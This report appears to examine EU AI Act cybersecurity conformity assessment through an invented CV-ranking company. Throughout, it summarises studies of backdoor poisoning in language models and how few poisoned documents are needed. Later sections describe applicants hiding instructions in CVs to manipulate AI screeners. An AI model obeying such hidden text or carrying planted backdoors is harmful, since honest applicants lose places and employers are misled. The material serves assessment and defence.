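Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents it takes to corrupt a language model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began normally and continued with a trigger phrase and random gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

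The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The researchers measured how much the trigger increased the unpredictability of a model's text. An increase of 50 already means noticeable damage, and with 250 documents the increase was above 200 at every size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words). That was 0.0035% of the standard amount of training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the training text. The same was true of fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further. When Souly and colleagues taught a model to answer harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

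Anthropic limits this study's finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and the researchers did not test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the study does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

Later experiments differed widely on how many poisoned examples an attack needs. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents on five models and never saw the harmful command, though they trained each model only once. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to teach an agent to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half the data. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90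 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2%) was enough.

| Experiment | Stage that the attacker poisoned | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | First training on web text | 100 | No working backdoor |
| Souly and colleagues | First training on web text | 250 | Gibberish after the trigger at every model size |
| Hu and colleagues | First training, followed by clean training | 250 | No success |
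| Hu and colleagues | First training, followed by clean training | 2,500 | Success on at most 1.4% of requests, with 32 attempts each |
| Hu and colleagues | First training, followed by clean training | About 500,000 | Largest models: 92.7% of requests with the file-path trigger and 10.5% with a rare string, with 32 attempts each |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning | 90 | More than 90% success |
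| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 | Successful runs become common |

The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs evidently depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the later training, so a standard shouldn't treat 250 as a safe limit or as a universal danger level. The finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data has held up better than that figure. *SilentCall* supports the finding for fine-tuning, and Seddik and Seddik offer a possible explanation. An attacker who uses a hundredth as much poison needs a trigger ten times as strong if the model can't learn new features, but only about three times as strong if it can learn to recognise the trigger as a feature.

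This matters for the hiring company because its limits are percentages. Its cap of 0.5% per customer allows 2,000 records in a training set of 400,000, but 20,000 if the set grows to four million. If the number of fakes determines the damage, the cap protects less as the training set grows. These experiments used language models, so the company should test its own model by planting the same number of fakes in a small and a large training set. Until then, capping the number of records as well as the share would be safer.

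### Whether clean training removes the poison

A provider may argue that later training on clean data has removed any backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened their backdoor slowly. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean training on people's preferences between answers deactivated a backdoor from fine-tuning. But in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% before that kind of training and 92.7% at the end. Their attacker had poisoned the first stage of training, which may explain the difference.

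An assessor therefore shouldn't accept clean training as a remedy without testing the system in both familiar and unfamiliar situations. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a backdoor in a coding agent that sometimes worked on tasks like those in its training data. With up to 10% poison, it never worked on other tasks, so a tester who tried only those would have missed it.

Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance, even when the trigger is known. Deleting the poisoned records and retraining the model is more reliable, so the company needs to know which records are poisoned.

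### Evidence that doesn't require finding the trigger

An assessor can instead examine how data enters the model and what a known amount of poison does to it. Four kinds of evidence help:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Who supplied each training record and when | False records from a customer whose identity is genuine |
| Access control | People without permission can't add or change records | Attackers with valid accounts, including staff |
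| Planted test poison | How many known fakes the filter catches, and what the rest do to the model | Attacks unlike the planted ones |
| Retraining comparison | How much one source of data changes the rankings | Triggers that no test application contains, and effects smaller than chance variation |

Provenance and access control work best for data from known suppliers. On the open web, anyone can leave a comment under an article. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a planted comment has a 0.13% chance of reaching a language model's training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 192,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. If the hiring company builds on a model trained on web data, it depends on the model supplier's evidence for the pretraining stage.

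Testers can plant poisoned documents to check whether a filter catches enough of them. If 250 documents can poison a model, an attacker who can submit 100,000 succeeds unless the filter catches more than 99.75%. The kind of document planted also matters. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, documents that stated the false rule in ordinary prose had a 92.7% success rate, compared with 3.2% for imitation conversations. The conversations would also be easier for a filter to recognise, so a company that planted only those would be testing its filter against the weaker attack.

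*RPP* (2026) presents a filter that is proven to detect a poisoned sample if its trigger exceeds a calculated size. Like certified robustness, the guarantee covers only some of the possible attacks. Smaller triggers rarely kept a high success rate in the tests, and the paper argues that attacks that succeed less than half the time don't need a defence. That standard seems too lenient for the company's certificate model, since a forger who fails once can try again by applying for another job.

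The company could retrain the model without one customer's records at a time and compare the results. With 200 customers and four hours per training run, this would take 33 days. Leaving out ten customers at a time would take a little over three days and, if the company groups similar accounts, could also expose the training firm's twelve accounts. The test applications must contain possible triggers, or the comparison will miss the backdoor, just as an ordinary accuracy test does. The company could add each certificate, school and employer named in the new records to otherwise unchanged applications and see how far they move.

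Chance can greatly affect these comparisons. Hu and colleagues trained three middle-sized models with the same share of poisoned data, and the attack's success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. A tester who trained only one model and happened to get the lowest result would badly underestimate the danger.

Access checks and repeated retraining with planted fakes can support the first two steps of the company's assurance case. Neither step requires searching for triggers, so if the tester's fakes are as good as an attacker's, the argument also covers certificates and phrases that nobody thought to look for in the real data.

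### Three ways to extract information

Confidentiality attacks leave the model unchanged, so accuracy tests can't reveal them either. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard lists three such attacks: membership inference, model inversion and model extraction. Its definition of confidentiality attacks also covers leaks of system prompts.

In membership inference, an attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data. An employer could use this to learn that an employee has applied for jobs elsewhere. The attack works because models often fit the records they were trained on slightly better than new ones, for example by predicting the hiring decision with more confidence. To test whether the attack works, the company randomly leaves some records out of training, and the tester tries to tell them from the rest. The choice has to be random because if all the training records came from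 2025 and all the others from 2026, the tester could succeed just by recognising the year.

In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct information about its training data, such as an applicant's previous salary. A correct guess isn't necessarily a leak, because someone who knows the applicant's job and age could often estimate the salary anyway. The test should therefore compare the attacker's guesses with guesses made using a model trained without the applicant's record, because only the improvement in accuracy is due to that record.

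In model extraction, an attacker copies the model by collecting its answers. To test for this, the tester gets a fixed number of queries, trains a copy, and measures how often the copy and the original rank pairs of new applications in the same order. If the copy agrees 90% of the time, a model built from public data might already agree 85% of the time, so the company should set its threshold for the difference between the two rates, as with inversion.

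### Why average accuracy misleads

Testers could score membership inference by the share of correct guesses, with 50% as the result of tossing a coin. This average can hide a serious leak. The following two invented attacks each face 10,000 records that were in the training data and 10,000 that were not:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Training records correctly identified | 200 (2%) | 6,000 (60%) |
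| Other records wrongly identified | 1 (0.01%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| Average accuracy | 51% | 60% |
| Share of accusations that are correct | 99.5% | 60% |

Attack B has the better average, but its accusations are unreliable. Attack A barely changes the average, yet it exposes 200 people with near certainty. The difference in reliability grows when few of the people an attacker checks were in the training data. If one person in a hundred was, about 67% of attack A's accusations would be correct, compared with 1.5% of attack B's.

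A better measure is the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. The tester sets the attack so that it mislabels no more than, for example, 0.1% of records outside the training data as training records, then measures the share of actual training records it identifies. Random guessing would also identify 0.1% of them. The hiring company could set its threshold for the true-positive rate at 1%, ten times the rate from guessing.

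Attack A's false accusation rate of 0.01% is only a rough estimate, since one false accusation among 10,000 records could occur even if the true rate were nearly 0.05%. The company should also report results separately for unusual records, because a model is more likely to memorise the record of the only applicant from a small profession than that of one of 5,000 accountants.

### What differential privacy guarantees

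A failed membership attack, like a failed search for misleading inputs, may only mean that the attacker was weak. Differential privacy can limit what every attacker learns. It is a property of the training procedure, which must include some randomness. Let *M* be the procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be any two training sets that differ by one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results:

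P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The usual way to achieve this is to limit each record's influence on each training step and then add random noise.

Suppose ε is 1 and δ is zero. Then e^ε is about 2.7, so no result is more than 2.7 times as likely with an applicant's record as without it. An attacker who starts with a 50% belief that the record was in the training data can justifiably raise that belief to at most 73%, whatever their method. The same calculation limits the true-positive rate:

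| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest justified belief, starting from 50% | Highest true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The company can use this to turn its goal into a value of ε. If the goal is that no attack identifies more than 1% of training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, e^ε can be at most 10, so ε can be at most about 2.3. With an ε of 8, the training procedure would still be differentially private, but the proof would rule out almost nothing at this false-positive rate.

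The allowance δ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition of differential privacy. With 400,000 records and a δ of 1 in 400,000, that procedure would publish one record in full on average.

An assessor should also check what counts as one record. An applicant who applied to 20 employers may appear 20 times in the training data. If ε is 1 per application and δ is zero, the guarantee for that person weakens to ε = 20. The company should define *D* and *D*′ as differing by all of one person's data.

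Among the criteria for the five attack classes, differential privacy comes closest to one that can be proved for all attackers, but it covers only one kind of goal. It doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model or extracting its system prompt. It also doesn't prevent guesses based on general patterns, such as estimating a salary from a job title. The noise it adds makes the model less accurate, often most for small groups, because it obscures their patterns most easily.

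### The gap between proof and audit

A proof gives an upper limit on leakage, and an audit gives a lower one. For the audit, the company creates 10,000 test records, randomly puts half of them into the training data and lets a tester guess which ones. If δ is negligible, the results imply that:

ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

Suppose the tester correctly identifies 250 of the 5,000 included records (5%) and wrongly labels 50 of the others as included (1%). The estimate is ln(5%/1%), or about 1.6. After allowing for sampling error, and treating the records as independent, the tester can claim only that ε is at least about 1.2. If the company has proved that ε is at most 8, the true value lies between about 1.2 and 8.

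The gap may exist because the tester used a weak attack, or because the proof allows for more than real attackers can do. Proofs often assume that the attacker sees the model after every training step, while the company's customers see only rankings from the finished model. An assessor can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right, so the company shouldn't advertise the audited 1.2 as its level of protection.

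An audit is more conclusive when it contradicts a proof than when it agrees with one. If the company claims an ε of 1 and the audit shows at least 1.2, the claim is very probably false. The proof may be correct, but the software may contain a mistake, such as adding too little noise. A standard could therefore require both a proof with a stated ε and an audit that does not contradict that value.

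### A goal for model flaws

Model flaws are the least defined of the Act's five classes, but the TrojAI programme is a useful starting point. Reese and colleagues found "natural trojans" in models that nobody had poisoned. These models had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, which attackers could exploit much like planted triggers. The shortcuts also caused false alarms in backdoor detectors.

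The ranking model could also learn a shortcut that nobody planted. If one large employer's successful applicants happened to use the same CV template, the model might favour that template in applications to other employers too, and anyone who noticed could sell it. Other applicants would lose interviews just as they would after a poisoning attack. A goal for model flaws could therefore cover both cases: "No feature irrelevant to the job shall lift an application by more than three places, whether somebody planted the preference or the model learned it by itself."

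To check this, a tester would take genuine applications and change one feature at a time, such as the template, the file name or the order of the hobbies. The company would have to list the features to be tested and justify its choice, because nobody can test every one. A second goal could cover known flaws, for example by requiring the company to fix or contain each one within 30 days and repeat the relevant test after every retraining. An undiscovered flaw would have no deadline, so this goal alone would reward a company for not looking. The standard would therefore also have to set a minimum amount of searching, such as two testers for a week before each major release.

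## Who gives the verdict, and when it must be given again

The hiring company gives the verdict on its own ranking software. Under the AI Act, it collects its test results in a file, decides whether the software meets Article 15 and signs an EU declaration of conformity. No outsider has to read the file before the software goes on sale. Some other systems need approval from an independent body, and a provider can use other laws to show that its system is secure. The table lists the routes after the 2026 amendment, which is worded in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026).

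| Route | Who applies the criteria | What they see | Without a cited standard for Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider | Everything the provider has | The provider checks the system directly against the Act and gets no presumption of conformity |
| Notified body (Annex VII) | An independent body that a state has designated | The technical file and, where necessary, the data and the model | Providers of biometric systems have to use this route |
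| Sector procedure (Article 43(3)) | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | The product's file, including its AI parts | The manufacturer can't choose self-assessment |
| Cybersecurity Act certificate (Article 42(2)) | Usually an accredited certification body | Whatever the certification scheme requires | The certificate still gives a presumption for the requirements it covers |
| Cyber Resilience Act (its Article 12) | Usually the same assessor as under the AI Act | The file behind the declaration of conformity | The route stays open, but the provider has to demonstrate the protection itself |
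| Common specifications (Article 41) | The same assessor as with a harmonised standard | The same evidence | The specifications take the standard's place, if the Commission adopts any |

A certificate, or compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, covers only cybersecurity. The provider still needs a conformity assessment for the other requirements, such as human oversight.

### Self-assessment

Under Annex VI, the hiring company checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed and monitored the software as the documentation describes. The company knows more than any outside assessor could, including which tests it abandoned and which engineers had doubts, but it also loses money if the verdict is negative.

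While the cybersecurity standard is missing, face recognition systems get more outside scrutiny, but recruitment systems still get none. A company that sells face recognition may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess it. Recruitment system providers assess their own systems in either case, because biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that can need a notified body. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to recruitment and the other uses in Annex III, but it must consider whether enough notified bodies are available.

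Small and medium-sized companies may also fill in a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. The amendment still requires these companies to provide the same level of protection. A short form could make it harder for an authority to reconstruct a company's reasoning later, so companies should keep their full test records even if the form has no room for them.

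### Notified bodies and regulated products

A notified body starts with the technical documentation and may see the training and test data where relevant. If the provider's tests don't convince it, it must run its own. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, once other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. This order protects trade secrets but is poorly suited to security testing, because a tester who can see the weights usually finds misleading inputs much faster. A provider that wants a convincing verdict could offer this access from the start.

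For products such as surgical robots, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the law covering the product, and the assessor also checks the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), the manufacturer may use this option only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the technical requirements for high-risk systems. One missing standard rules the option out, so the delay of prEN 18282 matters even to a manufacturer with no doubts about its security. If a product law and Annex III both cover a system, the product law's procedure applies.

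Member states have been slow to set up their conformity assessment frameworks, and the legislators evidently expected a shortage of notified bodies. The amendment lets a body that already assesses products such as medical devices apply once for designation under both laws, if the product law provides for this. It also lets existing bodies assess the AI requirements temporarily, if their current notification covers certain conditions on independence and competence.

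This temporary permission may end too early. A recital in the Council of the European Union's text grants it for 18 months from the amendment's entry into force, until 27 January 2028. The duties for AI in regulated products start about six months later. The article itself sets the same date only as the deadline for applying for designation, and does not clearly end the permission then. If the permission does end then, as the recital indicates, a body that applies just before the deadline could be unable to assess anything when manufacturers need it most.

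Assessors also lack a common procedure. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for a conformity assessment standard, and the working group that wrote the quality management standard was still drafting this one in October 2026. Confidentiality requirements apply to all ongoing projects, according to ETUC's newsletter, so most providers can't see how the draft handles software updates or how much an assessor must test independently.

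### Using other cybersecurity laws

Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting Article 15, but only under the three conditions in the Act's Article 12. Two concern the product's general security and the manufacturer's handling of vulnerabilities. The third is that the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A company that showed only encrypted storage and timely updates would not meet this third condition. The hiring company would still have to plant fake records and measure their effect on the rankings.

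Some systems also can't use this route. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software that customers install, so it probably doesn't apply if the hiring company offers its software only through a website. For certain security-critical products, such as firewalls, the cybersecurity part of the assessment follows the stricter procedures of the Cyber Resilience Act even if the AI Act would allow self-assessment.

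A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act gives a presumption of conformity only as far as it covers the requirements of Article 15. The EU's first certification scheme, EUCC, is based on the Common Criteria, which have no rating table suited to poisoned data. A certificate for the ranking software might therefore cover the login page and the storage of applications but not training. An assessor should read the certificate's scope before relying on it.

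The European Commission could also write the missing criteria itself, as common specifications. A provider that departs from these must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, a condition that Principle 3 of prEN 18282 lacks. But in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would help the hiring company choose its tests but would give it no presumption of conformity.

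### What reopens a verdict

Under the EU AI Act, notified bodies' certificates last at most four years for the uses in Annex III and five for regulated products. A self-assessment has no expiry date. Either way, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

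The hiring company retrains its model every few months, so it should plan for this in the first assessment. It could describe which data it will add, which parts of the software will stay the same, and which tests each new model must pass. Retraining within that plan would not count as a substantial modification. A plan that listed only "regular improvements" would cover almost any change and make the exception meaningless.

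The definition is hard to apply to unplanned changes, because the company can't know whether a change affects compliance until it repeats the tests. A notified body decides whether a change to a system it certified calls for a new assessment, but a company that assessed its own system makes that decision itself.

When someone publishes a new attack, the Act doesn't require a new conformity assessment, because the system hasn't been modified. Suppose a researcher shows how to hide instructions in a CV's font file, which the company's scanner doesn't check. Article 15 still applies throughout the system's life, and a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must correct, withdraw or disable it. A standard could make this duty checkable by requiring the file to include a dated list of the attacks it covers, and by setting a deadline, such as two weeks, for testing the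 system against new ones.

The company also has to look for problems once the software is in use. Its monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring company's duties begin. For the ranking software, useful signs would include a rush of new accounts before a retraining, or a sudden rise in the rankings of people who hold a particular certificate.

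The company must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. The Act defines these as events such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If fake records favour one training firm's customers, the applicants who lose interviews may not have suffered such a breach, so the company might have nothing to report. The attack would still be a good reason to reopen the verdict. If the company does have to report an incident, it may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities, so it should keep a copy of the poisoned model before it retrains.

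### Parts from suppliers

Another company makes many of the changes that matter. If the hiring company rents a language model over the internet, the supplier may suddenly replace it. The amended Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The hiring company should ask for a fixed model version, notice before any change, and time to test the replacement.

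Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this duty, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Even for such a model, the rule may have little effect when the hiring company downloads it from a public repository and never deals with the developer. The company then has to rely on its own tests, although it controls when the model changes.

An employer can also become a provider by accident, for example by adapting a general office assistant to rank job applicants. The provider's legal duties then pass to the employer, and the assistant's developer must hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. The developer is exempt from this obligation if it has clearly specified that its product is not to become a high-risk system. Developers can easily add such a clause, and an employer who overlooks it will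 have to prove the security of a system it knows little about.

### One update, worked through

Suppose the ranking software uses a supplier's language model to turn each CV into a list of skills and jobs, and the company's own model ranks applicants by these lists. The supplier then retires the language model and offers a newer one. In the company's tests of the old model, the scanner missed 5% of hidden instructions and the model followed 10% of those, so 0.5% of attacks succeeded, which was within the company's limit of 1%.

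The new model follows instructions better and obeys four in ten of the hidden instructions it receives. The attack success rate rises to 5% × 40% = 2%, although nobody has touched the scanner. The company has to go through its file and decide what still holds:

| Evidence | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Checks on new customers and the cap on their records | Yes, because neither depends on the language model |
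| The limit of three places, with the reasons for it | Yes, as long as the software has the same purpose |
| The scanner's false alarms on honest CVs | Yes, as long as the scanner stays the same and reads each CV before the model does |
| The success rate of hidden instructions | No, the testers have to attack the new model |
| The effect of planted fake records | No, because the ranking model has to learn from new lists |
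| The supplier's records of its training data | No, the new model needs its own |
| The proof of differential privacy | Only for each model separately |

Existing attacks are useful as a quick first check, because a single success shows the company that it has a problem. If they all fail, the company has learned little, because in NIST's experiment attacks designed for the new model worked far more often than existing ones.

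The privacy proof needs more care than the table suggests, because the guarantee weakens each time the company trains or retrains a model on the same person's data. If each model is trained with an ε of 1 and an applicant's data goes into four models in a year, the guarantees add up to an ε of 4. A customer who saved answers from all four models could justifiably raise a 50% suspicion that the applicant was in the data to as much as 98%, compared with 73% for one model. The company should therefore set a limit on the total ε.

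To get back under 1%, the company makes the scanner stricter. It now misses only 2% of hidden instructions, which brings the attack success rate down to 0.8%. But a stricter scanner probably also flags more honest CVs, so the company's earlier evidence on false alarms no longer applies. At a true rate of 0.8%, the software would also get through 299 trials without a successful attack only about 9% of the time. The company would do better to improve the scanner further before it starts the final test.

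Whether the law requires a new conformity assessment depends on the company's original plan. If the plan covered a change of language model and named these tests and limits, the company can release the update once it passes. If not, the safer reading is that the change affected compliance, because it quadrupled the success rate and forced a redesign of the scanner. The company might argue that compliance was never "affected" because the finished update still complies. It should still repeat the assessment, which takes little extra work because it has to run the tests anyway.

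### Who should have the authority

Critics object both to companies judging themselves and to the way Europe writes the criteria they use. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It had already pointed out, in questions quoted in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), that the public gets neither minutes of meetings nor a list of participants. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, and ensure a better balance of interests. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the standardisation system "ill-equipped" for newer challenges such as the risks of AI to consumers.

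The European Commission replies that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It also cites a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's members. The survey is weaker evidence than it sounds, because outsiders can't check the results and a head count doesn't show who had the time to write the drafts. The results are on an internal platform that shows only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission acknowledges that groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses struggle with the length and cost of the process, despite EU funding.

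Small businesses have some influence through their association, Small Business Standards, which leads the working group drafting the standard on conformity assessment. They have good reasons to want cheap assessments, which may or may not meet the needs of job applicants.

Defenders can point to the Commission's review as a second safeguard. In February 2025, about a dozen officials examined all the draft AI standards and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also rejected the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for quality management under the Act, because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. After a standard is published, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it. The restrictions on EN 18031 show that the Commission is willing to deny legal effect to part of a standard.

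For its final review, the Commission plans to use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and appropriate for showing compliance. These demands are sensible, but they could discourage tests in which skilled attackers invent new methods. The checklist also requires that a standard's requirements concern the product and not a company's competence or resources. A strict reading might exclude a rule that two experienced testers must spend ten days attacking the software. The reviewers should accept such a rule as part of the test method, because the result of a search for weaknesses means little unless the effort is stated.

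The Commission also says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows EU law and matches the legal requirements. A poorly chosen threshold could therefore escape its review. For example, a limit of three places in a ranking looks technical, but it also determines how many applicants may lose an interview, and the Act's term "appropriate" is too vague to show that the limit is wrong.

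The paywall has become less of a barrier for finished standards. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards, because their legal effects make them part of EU law. The standards requested in that case included rules on toy safety. The European Commission reads the ruling as applying only to standards cited in the Official Journal, which now include EN 18286 but not prEN 18282. The Commission also says it must withhold drafts and minutes unless an overriding public interest requires their release, because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

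The ruling leaves open whether such an interest exists. In a letter of April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Her decision of 25 November found no maladministration. According to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of their work is meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which are not a formal recommendation.

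Access to the finished text helps a company that has to comply, but comes too late for anyone who wants to change a threshold. The public can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but the drafters may leave those comments for a later edition. Publishing who took part and the reasons for each threshold would answer much of the criticism with little loss of expertise.

Self-assessment depends on checks after release. Authorities can demand a provider's documentation and data, and anyone may complain to them. If a developer sells ranking software built on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the software. The amendment allows the Office to inspect premises, order explanations and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. But a rejected applicant will rarely know that fake records affected the ranking, so complaints alone won't uncover many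 weak measures.

Requiring a notified body to assess every system in Annex III would probably create a long queue. Random checks would be more practical. If a fifth of self-assessed systems had inadequate protection, an authority that thoroughly tested 20 randomly chosen self-assessed systems would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one inadequately protected system. Each provider would also have to consider that an outsider might repeat its tests.

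## A worked assessment of a system that ranks job applications

Suppose an authority randomly checks the hiring company and asks why the company believes that hidden text in a CV can't put the wrong person on a shortlist. An outsider should be able to follow the reasoning in the company's file from the circumstances to the verdict. All figures for the company, its software and its tests are invented for illustration, but figures credited to named sources are real.

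### Hidden text in real applications

Applicants already hide text from recruiters. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, describes a British recruiter who turned all the text in a CV black and found a line addressed to ChatGPT. Another applicant hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a portrait photo.

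The largest measurement of hidden text in CVs comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which covered 196,682 CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ. A program first looked for text that a reader couldn't see, and a language model then judged whether the applicant had hidden it on purpose. This process flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%. In more than 90% of those, the hidden text listed things like skills or experience and contained no instructions. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, before employers commonly used language models, presumably to fool keyword searches.

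Other estimates differ widely. According to The Star, the hiring platform Greenhouse found tricks in 1% of CVs in the first half of 2025, while the staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10% of those it scans with AI. In a Greenhouse survey reported by Fortune (2025), 41% of American job seekers admitted to the practice. Some respondents probably understood the question more broadly, since the gap seems too large to come only from people who tried it once and also sent many ordinary applications. The hiring company uses 1% as its estimate.

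How often the trick works is less clear. One graduate told the newspaper that she got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after she added hidden prompts, but we can't tell from a single case what caused the change. Zhang and colleagues had no data on hiring decisions.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test in which two older models ranked ten applicants, half with ten years of experience and half with five. When one of the less experienced applicants added an instruction to the model to their application, that applicant rose by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. In a separate test with equally experienced applicants, the advantage shrank as more of them added instructions. The hiring company should therefore alter only one CV per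 list in its tests, to measure the attack at its strongest.

Some scientists have also hidden instructions in their manuscripts to influence AI reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such manuscripts. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one hidden instruction, and the model reviewed the paper favourably both with and without it. However, controlled studies cited in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) found that hidden instructions raised ratings. A test therefore has to compare how the system responds to each document with and without the hidden text.

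### The first page of the file

Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use under Annex III, so the company has to meet Article 15. Its file begins with these entries:

| Entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Each vacancy attracts 100 applicants, who upload one PDF each and never see their rank. The software shortlists ten, and recruiters read only those ten CVs. |
| Asset | The shortlist |
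| Vulnerability | The language model reads all the text in a PDF, including text that people can't see, and may obey or believe it. |
| Threat | An applicant who has read the job advertisement hides instructions or invented qualifications in a CV. |
| Risk | Of 20,000 applications a year, 200 contain hidden text. If 1% of these succeed, two people a year lose a place to someone who cheated. |
| Goal | Hidden text must not put anyone on the shortlist who would not otherwise be there. |

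The goal covers hidden qualifications as well as hidden instructions, which matters because hidden qualifications are far more common. It doesn't cover lies in the visible text. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) treats those as a fact-checking problem, since the model is supposed to read visible claims.

Checking that an applicant "would not otherwise be there" is difficult because a model can score the same CVs differently each time. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had models score the same CVs seven times and compared each run's top five with the top five by average score. About 30% of the applicants in the top five by average score were missing from the top five in a typical run with GPT-6 Luna, and about 18% with GPT-6.1 Sol. If the hiring company ranked a list once with hidden text and once without, it could easily mistake this variation for a successful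 attack.

The company therefore ranks each list 20 times without hidden text and uses only CVs that never make the shortlist. Even these could have a true chance of nearly 14% of being shortlisted. So if a CV with hidden text makes the shortlist, the testers rank both versions another 20 times, and count a success if the altered version is shortlisted at least five more times than the original. Chance alone would rarely produce that difference. However, with this rule the testers would usually miss hidden text that raised a CV's chance from zero to 10%.

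### The first set of measures

The company's first measures cover all five functions in the Act:

| Function | Illustrative measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | A scanner removes hidden instructions before the model reads the CV. |
| Detect | The software logs every removal and alerts staff if the number suddenly rises. |
| Respond | The software holds back the shortlist until a recruiter has looked at the flagged CV. |
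| Resolve | The company ranks the applicants again without the hidden text and corrects any shortlist already sent out. |
| Control | A recruiter compares each shortlisted CV with the job requirements, and the next applicant on the list replaces anyone who doesn't meet them. |

The replacement rule matters because removing an unqualified applicant helps the person who lost the place only if that person moves up. But the rule helps only when the recruiter notices a problem, and an applicant who meets the requirements but ranked fifteenth could use hidden text to reach the top ten and still look suitable.

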